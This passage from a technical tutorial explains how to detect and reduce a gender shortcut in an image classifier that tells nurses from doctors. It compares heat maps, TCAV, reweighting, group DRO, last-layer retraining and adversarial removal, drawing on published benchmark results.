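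If gender and job label are perfectly correlated in the available photographs, the builder needs photographs from another source, edited photographs, or a method that doesn't depend on the classifier's mistakes, such as a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction or a test of whether the network represents gender.

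## Looking at what the classifier attends to

A heat map marks the parts of a photograph that influenced a classifier's output. Developers can make one for every image in the dataset, including those the classifier labeled correctly. If the heat maps mostly highlight faces and hair, the classifier may be using gender.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern, such as an ear or a collar, appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), combines these grids into a single heat map for a chosen class.

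It starts with the network's score $y^c$ for class $c$, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The gradient of this score shows how much it would change if the value in a given cell of a feature map rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all $Z$ cells of feature map $A^k$, where $A_p^k$ is the value in cell $p$, to get one weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}$$

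It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and replaces negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For example, suppose a network has two feature maps, one for long hair and one for stethoscopes, and the photograph shows a female doctor.

| Feature map | Value at the head | Value at the chest | Weight for "nurse" | Weight for "doctor" |
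|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 4 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stethoscope | 0 | 2 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The sum for "nurse" is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 at the head and 2 × −0.3 = −0.6 at the chest, which becomes zero. The "nurse" heat map therefore shows only the head, and the "doctor" heat map shows only the chest, with a value of 0.6. It is worth making both, because the "nurse" map alone does not show that the stethoscope counted against "nurse".

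Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes. Keeping them raised the error in locating objects on ImageNet from 59.7% to 75.0%.

The heat map is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells for networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16. Software also usually rescales each map's brightness for display, so the chest in the "doctor" map would look as bright as the head in the "nurse" map, even though the chest's value is less than a third of the head's.

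Selvaraju and colleagues checked whether the highlighted regions matter by covering patches of 2,510 images and measuring how much the score changed. These changes agreed only weakly with the Grad-CAM values, with a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An older method, guided backpropagation, reached 0.168.

### The original nurse and doctor study

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each occupation from an image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set.

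The Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues then checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule based on gender alone would have labelled about 86% of these images correctly. The 500 images included roughly 55 female doctors and 18 male nurses, so gender and label were much less correlated than in the partial set.

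The researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network's accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. In one photograph of a nurse, both networks predicted the right label, but the heat map fell on the face for the original network and on the short sleeves for the retrained one. In two photographs of doctors, the original network predicted "nurse", with heat maps on the face and hair, while the retrained network predicted "doctor", with heat maps on the white coat and stethoscope.

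This is a good example of using a heat map to find a real problem in the data. It is weaker evidence that heat maps reliably detect bias, because Selvaraju and colleagues show only a few examples and don't report accuracy for each group. Counting the men and women in the training images would also have revealed the imbalance.

### How many heat maps point to gender

Tong and Kagal tested the method more systematically on their five AlexNet models, each trained on a different gender mix. They first listed the features that would indicate gender bias: the face, head, hair and gender-specific headwear. Hijabs counted, but surgical caps did not, because both men and women wear them. They then examined 50 Grad-CAM heat maps for each of the four groups, or 200 per model.

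The table shows the number that fell on a listed feature and how many of those occurred with a wrong prediction. The last column shows each model's error rate averaged over the four groups, calculated from its accuracies.

| Training images following the pattern | Heat maps indicating bias | Of these, wrong predictions | Error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 19 (50%) | 30% |
| 75% | 40 | 13 (33%) | 23% |
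| 50% | 32 | 7 (22%) | 22% |
| 25% | 36 | 8 (22%) | 24% |
| 0% | 38 | 14 (37%) | 27% |

The model trained on complete correlation produced 38 heat maps indicating bias and the balanced model produced 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who examined only the balanced model would see 32 heat maps highlighting faces and hair and might conclude that it was biased.

The error rate for images whose heat maps focused on gendered features is more informative. In the balanced model, it was about the same as the overall error rate. In the model trained on complete correlation, it was 50% (19 of 38), compared with 30% overall. Female doctors and male nurses, the groups that break the pattern, accounted for 15 of the 19 errors but only half of the 38 heat maps.

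But this comparison needs images of female doctors and male nurses with correct occupation labels, and a builder who has those can measure accuracy in each group directly. Tong and Kagal found that examining a heat map takes about as much work as labelling one attribute. They suggested that heat maps might save work when several attributes could be responsible, since one map can point to any of them. But a strong shortcut can hide a weaker one. In a test with basketball and volleyball players, most of the heat maps highlighted the jersey and shorts, which made it difficult to estimate the effect of gender.

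### Testing the network for a concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a classifier is to a property such as gender, instead of to a location in the image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects pictures of the concept, such as photographs of women, and a set of random pictures for comparison. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers at a chosen layer, and the user trains a linear classifier on these lists to separate the two sets. The direction $v_C$ that best separates them represents the concept.

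The next step measures whether moving an image's numbers slightly in that direction would raise the score for a class. If $f(x)$ is the list of numbers for image $x$ and $h_c$ is the class score calculated from it, the sensitivity is

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_c\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C,$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S_C(x)$ is positive. If moving towards "women" raises the nurse score for 450 of 500 nurses, the TCAV score is 0.9. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep only concepts whose average score differs significantly from 0.5. In widely used ImageNet networks, they found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

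The concept pictures can come from anywhere, so TCAV works on a classifier trained on the complete set without any photographs of female doctors. Tong and Kagal tried it on the same five models, using 100 pictures each of men and women in various occupations. All scores are percentages, and the accuracy gap between the favoured and unfavoured groups is in percentage points.

| Training images following the pattern | "Men" for doctor | "Women" for doctor | "Men" for nurse | "Women" for nurse | Average difference | Accuracy gap |
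|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 54 | 98 | 56 | 44.0 | 19.4 |
| 75% | 96 | 57 | 93 | 57 | 37.5 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 89 | 82 | 90 | 84 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 58 | 91 | 60 | 92 | 32.5 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 62 | 94 | 61 | 98 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

The difference between the two concepts separates the balanced model from the others far better than the number of heat maps did, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the bias does. The model trained with 75% of images following the pattern had a difference of 37.5, close to the 44.0 of the model trained with complete correlation. Its accuracy gap, however, was only about a fifth as large.

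In the model trained only on male doctors and female nurses, moving towards "men" raised the nurse score for 98% of the images, although we would expect it to lower the score. It may have raised the doctor score by more, which would still favour "doctor". TCAV can't show whether it did, because it records only whether a class's score rises, not by how much.

The choice of pictures also matters. Tong and Kagal used gender pictures that showed mostly white people, and they point out that a set of pictures of men may also represent white shirts or offices. Close-up portraits from a standard face collection worked badly, probably because the photographs of doctors and nurses showed more of the body.

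### Grouping thousands of heat maps

Thousands of heat maps are too many to examine carefully one by one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) groups them automatically using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

The heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. SpRAy shrinks these heat maps to a common size, measures how similar they are, and uses spectral clustering to find groups. A large jump between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers the clustering produces, suggests that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at examples from each group and decides whether the classifier is using something it shouldn't.

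Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier that recognised horses and found four groups of heat maps. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on a photographer's source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting the tag out considerably weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

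SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when looking through heat maps by eye. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

In the nurse and doctor task, SpRAy might produce one group of heat maps centred on heads and another centred on uniforms. It would work less well if every heat map covered both. Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that SpRAy struggles with complex features and very small groups. A simpler option is to average the heat within each labelled part of the picture, such as face, hair and coat, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) does.

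### Heat maps that highlight things the network does not use

A source tag has sharp edges and high contrast, so a heat map might highlight it even if the classifier doesn't use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some with a watermark on half of each, and some with no watermarks. Only the first group could use the watermark as a shortcut, and its performance dropped when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

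All five heat-map methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions, even for networks trained without watermarked pictures. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heat map highlighted that area, while the training condition explained at most 3%.

The five methods included the one Lapuschkin and colleagues used, with the same settings. The heat map alone would not have been enough to support their conclusion about horses, but the conclusion still holds because cutting out and pasting in the tag changed the classifier's output.

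Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which did well in a small demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A network learned to associate a white square in the corner of an image with the label "automobile". The brightest point of its Grad-CAM heat map fell on the square in every image that had one, and on the same corner in 92% of images without one. The second result makes sense if the network also uses the square's absence as evidence, but someone who saw only images without the square would find a bright spot over nothing in particular.

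### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some models to rely on a planted signal and others to ignore it. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. They tested four heat-map methods (again not Grad-CAM), TCAV, and a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction.

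When the researchers knew what to look for, the heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also gave false alarms. On hand X-rays with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Heat maps from the simplest method scored 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that ignored it.

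They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The table gives the median rating for the classifier that relied on a planted signal.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
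| None | 4 | 4 |

People who had not been warned did not clearly reject the faulty classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. Someone building a nurse and doctor classifier is like the warned group, because they already have reason to suspect gender, so these results favour TCAV over a heat map for checking whether the classifier relies on it.

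People also misread heat maps of simpler shortcuts. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a caption naming the object, then asked 50 people to judge from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The heat maps may still contain information that people can't see. Replying to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell from a heat map whether a model relied on a planted signal. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple computer-generated shapes. But it learned from 140 models whose reliance on the signal was already known, and few builders could train that many for comparison.

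Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that networks can predict a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features involved. A heat map of such a scan might correctly mark the regions the network used without helping the reader recognise the cue.

### Measuring the overlap between two heat maps

Instead of judging heat maps by eye, a builder can compare the one for occupation with one for gender. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for this in *Attention IoU*. It scales both heat maps so that their values add up to 1, giving values $p_i$ and $q_i$ at position $i$, and computes

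$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, q_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{p_i + q_i}{2}\right)^2}.$$

Identical heat maps score 1 and those with no overlap score 0. In a picture with just two regions, head and coat, the score is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 if the occupation map is split evenly between them and the gender map is entirely on the head. The same formula can compare a heat map with an outline of the object the classifier should use.

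Serianni and colleagues first tested the measure on Waterbirds, comparing Grad-CAM heat maps with outlines of the birds. As the share of training images that followed the pattern rose from 50% to 100%, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. These are relative declines of 42% and 74%, so the score fell along with accuracy but not in proportion to it, although Serianni and colleagues describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional.

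Of the CelebA attributes compared with "Male", wearing lipstick had the most similar heat map, with a score of 0.94. Lipstick and gender are strongly correlated in the labels. To detect lipstick, the network relied on the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, much as it did for gender.

Eyeglasses also had a high score, 0.86, although they are only weakly correlated with gender. To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained separate gender classifiers on people with and without glasses. For people with glasses, the gender heat map moved from the eyes to the mouth. The original heat maps overlapped because glasses and some cues to gender occupy the same part of the face, so a high score alone does not prove that a network uses a shortcut.

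Their result for blond hair matters to anyone who uses CelebA to test debiasing methods. They varied the correlation between hair and gender in the training set. As the correlation weakened, the overlap with the gender heat map fell for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair. They suspect that an unlabelled feature is connected with both blond hair and gender, and warn that balancing the dataset might therefore do little. That warning seems too strong, since subsampling greatly reduced worst-group error on this task in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. The heat maps may have stayed the same while the network changed which features it used within the same region.

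### When to use a heat map

A good heat map can show where in the photograph the evidence lies, but not which property of that region the network used. A bright area over a nurse's head could reflect her hair and face, or it could reflect a surgical mask, which is legitimate evidence of occupation. The map also doesn't show how much the region mattered, since a face can be bright even when the classifier would give the same label if the person were a man.

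If the builder has enough images of female doctors and male nurses, measuring accuracy in each group is quicker than making heat maps and answers the question directly. Heat maps are more useful when those images are missing, as with the complete set, or when the suspected shortcut is a separate object such as a desk or a hospital logo. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected feature and making the heat map for the class associated with it. For gender, that means making heat maps for the "nurse" score on images of women and the "doctor" score on images of men.

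The builder can then edit the part of the image that the heat map highlights and see whether the prediction changes. If the heat map highlights the head of a male doctor in a surgical mask, one edit could remove the mask and another could keep the mask but give him a woman's face. If the probability of "doctor" falls sharply only after the second edit, that would suggest the classifier relies on gender.

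## Breaking the correlation when some conflicting images exist

When the training set contains some conflicting images, as the partial set does, a builder can increase their influence or try to stop the network from using gender. Most methods for this need a gender label for every training image, and all become unreliable when a group has only ten images.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting makes each conflicting image in the partial set count 49 times as much as an ordinary one. Sampling has much the same effect. The training program picks one of the four groups at random, then picks an image from that group. In 1,000 draws, each image of a female doctor comes up about 25 times on average, and each image of a male doctor about 0.5 times. Sagawa and colleagues used sampling to implement reweighting in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds.

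A large network can memorise the 20 conflicting images, so the builder has to stop training early or use a strong regularisation penalty. Labelling mistakes also do more harm. If one of the ten "female doctors" is really a man, his image supports the gender rule and counts 49 times as much as it should.

Equal weights can also be wrong, because some groups are harder to learn than others. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, reweighting gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from standard training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that reweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

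Subsampling the partial set leaves 40 images, ten from each group. Gender then no longer predicts the label, but other features might by chance. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is unrelated to occupation and present half the time. It has about a 0.2% chance of sorting at least 30 of the 40 images correctly, so about 22 of 10,000 independent features like it would do so. With all 1,000 images, practically none would sort 75% of them correctly.

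In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on small random subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. These subsets kept the 95% pattern, so a tenth of the data would include only about six waterbirds on land. But they also found that choosing subsets with a weaker correlation did not reliably produce a robust classifier, so balancing the groups does not guarantee that 40 images will be enough. A builder who subsamples should start from a pretrained network, and can train several copies on different draws of the ordinary images and average their predictions.

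### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $q_g$ for each group. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm draws images from a group $g$, computes their loss $\ell_g$, and makes two updates:

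$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g} \;\;\text{(then rescale all the weights to add up to 1)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell_g$$

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the step sizes. Suppose a network detects only gender, with a loss of 0.02 on each of the two large groups and 3.91 on each of the two small ones, female doctors and male nurses, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. If the network stayed the same for ten updates per group, the weight of each small group would rise from 0.25 to 0.49, and the weight of each large group would fall to 0.01. If the network then learned to recognise male nurses but not female doctors, most of the weight would move to female doctors. Reweighting would instead keep the weight of every group at 0.25 throughout training.

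Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (shaped like a single valley), some choice of fixed weights gives the same result as group DRO. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In their counterexample with two data points, group DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

Group DRO depends heavily on regularisation. Once a network fits every training image, even the highest group loss is close to zero, so the method has almost nothing left to correct. The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-50 trained with group DRO.

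| Dataset | Regularisation | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 85.1 | 88.3 |

The strong penalties were 10,000 times the usual setting on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. With standard regularisation, group DRO did no better than standard training on CelebA. It helped somewhat on Waterbirds, scoring 76.9% against 60.0% for standard training, although Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it did no better there either.

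Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant the builder tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

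The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$. In the partial set, this value would add 0.63 to the loss for female doctors and 0.09 to the loss for male doctors. Female doctors would then count as the worse group unless their training loss was at least 0.54 lower than the male doctors' loss, which is impossible once the male doctors' loss is below 0.54. A smaller constant would probably suit groups of ten better.

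When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the methods over the same range of penalties and stopping points, group DRO beat reweighting by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, 5.6 on CelebA and 12.9 on MultiNLI. Group DRO takes less than 5% longer per pass through the data, so someone who already has group labels loses little by trying both.

### Finding the conflicting images without gender labels

If the training images have no gender labels, a network's mistakes can help find the conflicting images, because a network that has learned only the gender rule gets exactly those images wrong.

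Just Train Twice (2021) trains a network for a short time, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains a second network with a higher weight on those images. The first network's training has to stop early because, after long training, the network may have memorised the conflicting images and classify them all correctly.

Learning from Failure (2020) trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss function that emphasises images it already finds easy, which pushes it further towards the shortcut. The second gives each image the weight

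$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{first}}(x) + \ell_{\text{second}}(x)},$$

so an image counts for more if the first network gets it badly wrong. Suppose the first network uses only gender and the second is still guessing, with a loss of 0.69 on every image. A female doctor's weight is then 3.91/4.60 = 0.85 and a male doctor's is 0.02/0.71 = 0.03, a ratio of about 30.

Both methods assume that mistakes are mostly conflicting images. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out when this is true. If a share $\rho$ of the images follow the pattern, and the first network departs from the shortcut rule on a share $\varepsilon$ of images in every group, then

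$$P(\text{conflicting} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For the partial set, $\rho = 0.98$.

| Departures from the gender rule ($\varepsilon$) | Conflicting images among the mistakes | Ordinary images among the mistakes | Share that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | about 20 | about 20 | 50% |
| 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
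| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, a method that raises the weight of every mistake would mostly emphasise ordinary photographs that are blurred, mislabelled or otherwise hard to classify. This is less of a problem in Waterbirds because 5% of its images conflict. At $\varepsilon = 2\%$, 72% of the mistakes there would be on conflicting images.

Garg and colleagues also built a classifier, the neural classification tree (NCT), that splits each class into an easy and a hard branch based on the network's mistakes. The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds over water and 73% of the blond men. But 26% of the blond women also went to the hard branch, and the CelebA training set has about 16 times as many blond women as blond men. Women could therefore outnumber men in that branch, a risk that Garg and colleagues acknowledge for imbalanced data.

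Other methods use more than whether the first model labels each image correctly. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, train the first model to estimate its own uncertainty as well as the label. They then recalibrate the model on a separate set of images, using that uncertainty to weight its mistakes.

### Tuning without group labels

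Just Train Twice needs no gender labels for training, but someone still has to choose how long to train the first network and how much weight to put on its mistakes. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when these settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation images, but only 62.5%, about the same as standard training, when they were chosen by average accuracy.

The same thing would happen with the partial set, where the gender rule has a higher average accuracy than an occupation rule that is right 95% of the time. A builder without gender labels for the validation images would reject the better classifier. Labelling gender in a few hundred validation images takes comparatively little work and gives most of the benefit if enough of those images are conflicting.

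In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender split datasets with the same four group sizes as the partial set into 800 training and 200 validation images. This left two validation images in each small group, so only four conflicting images in total. A classifier that gets half of the conflicting images right has a 1 in 16 chance of labelling all four correctly. Among 20 such classifiers, there is about a 72% chance that at least one does so and appears to handle conflicting images perfectly.

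Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy often pointed to the wrong settings, especially for methods with many settings to tune. They suggest that group DRO gave steadier results partly because it has few settings. A builder with 20 conflicting images should therefore compare only a handful of candidates. Cross-validation also helps: the builder can divide the conflicting images into five parts, train five times with a different part left out each time, and pool the results. All 20 images are then used to choose the settings, instead of only four.

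### Retraining the last layer

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), a correction that takes much less computation. The builder trains a network in the standard way, then retrains only the last layer on a small set in which all four groups are the same size.

This works if the frozen layers already extract the signs of occupation and the last layer merely gives gender too much weight. Menon and colleagues found that the groups remained well separated in a trained network's features, which supports that assumption, at least for the benchmarks they used.

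Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested how far the damage extends into the earlier layers. They compared networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data containing a shortcut, and retrained different parts of each on the other kind of data. For a network made of a feature extractor and a final classifier, the extra error caused by the shortcut splits into two parts:

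$$\text{err}_{\text{shortcut}} - \text{err}_{\text{clean}} = \big(\text{err}_{\text{shortcut}} - \text{err}_{\text{retrained}}\big) + \big(\text{err}_{\text{retrained}} - \text{err}_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{retrained}}$ is the error after retraining only the final classifier on clean data. For example, if the network with the shortcut has an error of 40%, the clean network 10% and the retrained one 18%, then retraining recovers 22 of the 30 points. It doesn't recover the other 8 because the extractor has lost some of the information about the core feature.

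Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four architectures into six blocks each and tested them on Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs with a digit as a watermark. No single block accounted for the whole effect. The early layers were mostly responsible for encoding the spurious feature, and the later layers for losing the core feature. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt there is a general rule for choosing which layers to retrain.

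This means a builder can't assume the network has learned features that distinguish the occupations, although last-layer retraining can still recover much of the accuracy, even if it cannot recover all of it. To check quickly what the network has learned, a builder can retrain the last layer and measure accuracy on new images of female doctors and male nurses.

The balanced set should come from images the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender had too few images to hold any back, so they reused 32 training images, eight per group. On most datasets, the network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. In the partial set, holding back half of each small group would give a balanced set of 20 images, but the network would then learn its features from only ten conflicting images.

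### Removing gender with an adversary

Adversarial removal tries to make gender unreadable from the network's features. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict gender from those features, and the classifier is penalised when it succeeds. In its usual form, the objective is

$$\min_{f,\,h}\; \max_{a}\; \sum_{i} \Big[\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big) - \lambda\, \ell\big(a(f(x_i)),\, s_i\big)\Big],$$

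where $f$ extracts the features, $h$ predicts the occupation $y_i$, $a$ is the adversary, $s_i$ is the gender label, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the builder is willing to give up.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, turned to this method after finding that equal numbers of men and women did not solve the problem. They used COCO, where the task is to name the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where the task is to name the activity. To measure bias amplification, they trained one network to guess gender from the classifier's outputs and another to guess it from the true labels, after adding enough random errors to the labels to match the classifier's performance. The measure is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. All figures are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

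| Dataset | Training images | Gender guessed from the classifier's outputs | Gender guessed from labels with random errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Original | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 |
| COCO | Balanced | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 |
| imSitu | Original | 76.93 | 56.46 | 20.47 |
| imSitu | Balanced | 74.83 | 53.20 | 21.63 |

Balancing made gender harder to guess from the labels, but the difference hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, if men and women cook equally often in the training images but children are often present when someone is cooking, a network may associate children with cooking. Because children appear more often with women overall, the network may then label more women as cooking.

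The comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The network that guesses gender from the classifier's outputs is given raw scores, while the network it is compared with is given only yes-or-no labels. A classifier could label every nurse correctly but give the women scores of 99% and the men scores of 90%. Gender could then be guessed from the scores but not from the labels. Balancing also reduced how often gender could be guessed correctly from the COCO outputs, from 70% to 63%. The results are good evidence that gender still influences a classifier after balancing, but not that balancing has no effect.

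Adversarial removal reduced the amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Blurring or masking the people and adding noise to the features gave worse trade-offs between amplification and accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that the method worked better on the features inside the network than on the image itself.

The partial set poses another problem because occupation itself predicts gender there. An adversary given only a person's occupation would predict gender with 98% accuracy. To lower that accuracy, the classifier would have to discard information about occupation too. The builder can avoid this by weighting the four groups equally in the adversary's loss, so that occupation alone predicts gender with only 50% accuracy. But the adversary then depends on the same ten female doctors and ten male nurses as every other method.

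### A comparison with ten images in each small group

The most relevant test for the partial set is one of Delzer and Bender's datasets: CelebA hair colour with 490, 10, 10 and 490 images in the four groups and gender as the spurious attribute. They trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters and then tried to correct it with five methods. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested three that build on explanation techniques:

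- P-ClArC finds a direction for gender in the network's features, as TCAV does, and gives every image the same value along it.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but fine-tunes the network with a penalty on the square of its sensitivity to gender.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher decides that the true label is still the same, the edited image joins the training set under that label.

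The table also shows their results for a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the task is to judge maturity and the shortcut is size. The smallest group in that set had 93 training images. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Hair colour, average of the groups | Hair colour, worst group | Follicles, average of the groups | Follicles, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
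| No correction | 72.7 | 38.2 | 72.5 | 48.1 |
| DFR | 73.1 | 35.8 | 82.7 | 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.0 | 39.4 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 74.4 | 38.8 | 76.6 | 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5 | 55.8 | 79.8 | 66.7 |
| CFKD | 79.1 | 52.1 | 83.9 | 66.7 |

With ten images in each small group, DFR and group DRO gave practically no improvement on hair colour. Of the 165 people in the smallest test group, the original network classified 63 correctly, group DRO 65 and DFR 59. On the follicles, both methods raised worst-group accuracy by around 20 points. The larger groups in the follicle task are a likely reason for the better results, though the tasks differ in other ways, including a weaker correlation among the follicles.

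Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally work better, with CFKD the most consistent, but this conclusion needs some qualification. Their teacher for CFKD was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. They also applied group DRO to a finished network, although developers normally train with it from the start, and DFR had to reuse training images. RR-ClArC did well on hair colour, but small changes to its settings often changed its results drastically.

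Pretraining might also have helped, and a builder with 1,000 photographs would normally start from a pretrained network.

### Recent scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

On the standard benchmarks, the methods have many more conflicting images to work with and score much higher. One of the strongest recent methods, SCER, comes from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. It computes the average feature vector of each group. The difference between men and women with the same label gives a spurious direction, and the difference between labels within the same gender gives a core direction. SCER adds two terms to the worst-group loss:

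$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$$

The first extra term penalises weights that align with the spurious direction, and the second rewards weights that align with the core direction. In the partial set, two of the four averages would come from ten images each, so both directions would be imprecise.

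The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. ExMap, one of the methods that need no group labels, groups the training images by clustering their heat maps.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.3 | 40.3 | Garg and colleagues |
| Standard training | None | 69.1 | 62.6 | Park and colleagues |
| ExMap | None | 92.5 | 84.4 | Garg and colleagues |
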